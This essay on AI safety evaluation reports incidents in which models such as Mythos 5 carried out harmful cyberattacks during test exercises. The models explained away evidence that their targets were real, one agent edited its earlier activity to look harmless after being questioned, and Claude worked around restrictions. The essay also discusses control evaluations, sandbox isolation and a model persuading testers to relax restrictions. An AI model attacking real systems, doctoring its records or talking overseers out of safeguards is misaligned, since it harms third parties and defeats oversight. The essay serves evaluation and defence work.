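Good behaviour in a simulation is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replication of a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognising a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

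Bad behaviour is also open to dispute, since a model may say that it acted only because nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this excuse using simulated versions of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

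That seems right, especially because the same reasoning appeared when the targets were real. An evaluator who dismissed every attack that followed the words "this is a simulation" would have dismissed the AISI incident. Good behavior in a simulation is weaker evidence, though, since the model may be behaving well only because it noticed the simulation.

Control evaluations avoid part of this problem because they assume the model is subversive instead of trying to find out. Testers can instruct a model to play the adversary, so it matters less whether the model treats the environment as real. The evaluations still need realistic consumers of the model's text. The furniture shop's testers could use the real chat page, the real parser and a copy of the ticket database on a sealed network, with their own server in place of every outside site. An image request would then reach the testers' server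 as it would reach a stranger's, but no customer data would leave the network.

This arrangement can't include another company's service, such as Slack's preview server. The shop can test that connection separately with harmless text written by its own engineers. The two results together are less convincing than one complete test, but the shop doesn't have to give a possibly hostile model access to the internet.

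### Operational failure or misalignment?

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat the systems they found as simulated. By 31 August it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

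The September assessment placed much more weight on the models. Anthropic calls Claude's two problems *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they were based only on what Claude said it believed.

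Several experiments supported the change. Researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted its run from particular points. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Analysis of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less confident than its words implied.

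The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped after it identified its target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

The September account is more convincing because it tests what the models did when the evidence changed. The operational explanation can also be true, since an open network connection made the harm possible and the models' behaviour determined how they used it. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated.

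The cause makes little difference to someone closing a pathway because, as AISI (2026) wrote in its own follow-up, test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The cause matters more when deciding which other systems to check. Fixing a misconfigured network would be enough if that were the only problem, but if the model also tends to explain away evidence, any other system that gives it a similar pathway needs checking.

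Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The cases it disclosed in October are some evidence against too sharp a distinction, because Claude also sometimes worked around restrictions during internal use, though those cases were much milder.

None of this shows that a model was subversive in the sense a control evaluation assumes. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own four incidents. The AISI case is more troubling with regard to evading oversight, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly questioned its proposed code. It was apparently still trying to complete the challenge, but a safeguard must handle altered records whatever the motive. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which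 may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees about confidential matters.

### Unknown flaws and persuasion

An inventory can list the software that isolates a test, but not the flaws nobody has found in it. OpenAI's incident shows that such flaws are a practical risk. The entry for a sandbox should therefore name the software and its version and list what would still limit the damage if the sandbox failed, instead of reading "no effect outside". Keeping valuable passwords and customer data out of the environment helps even when the flaw is unknown.

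People are harder to test. An entry can record the largest refund a human agent at the furniture shop may issue, but not how likely the agent is to believe a persuasive falsehood. Testing staff without their knowledge would raise ethical problems, and staff who knew about the test would probably be more suspicious than usual. One maintainer's refusal in the AISI incident is weak evidence of how another would respond.

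Testers can reduce the risk of persuasion by limiting what any one person can do and by requiring a second person, who has not been talking to the model, to approve serious actions. They should also count themselves among the consumers of the model's text, because the model might persuade them to relax a restriction. If a control evaluation left persuasion out, they should report the result as "the safeguards held, assuming that nobody was persuaded to remove them".
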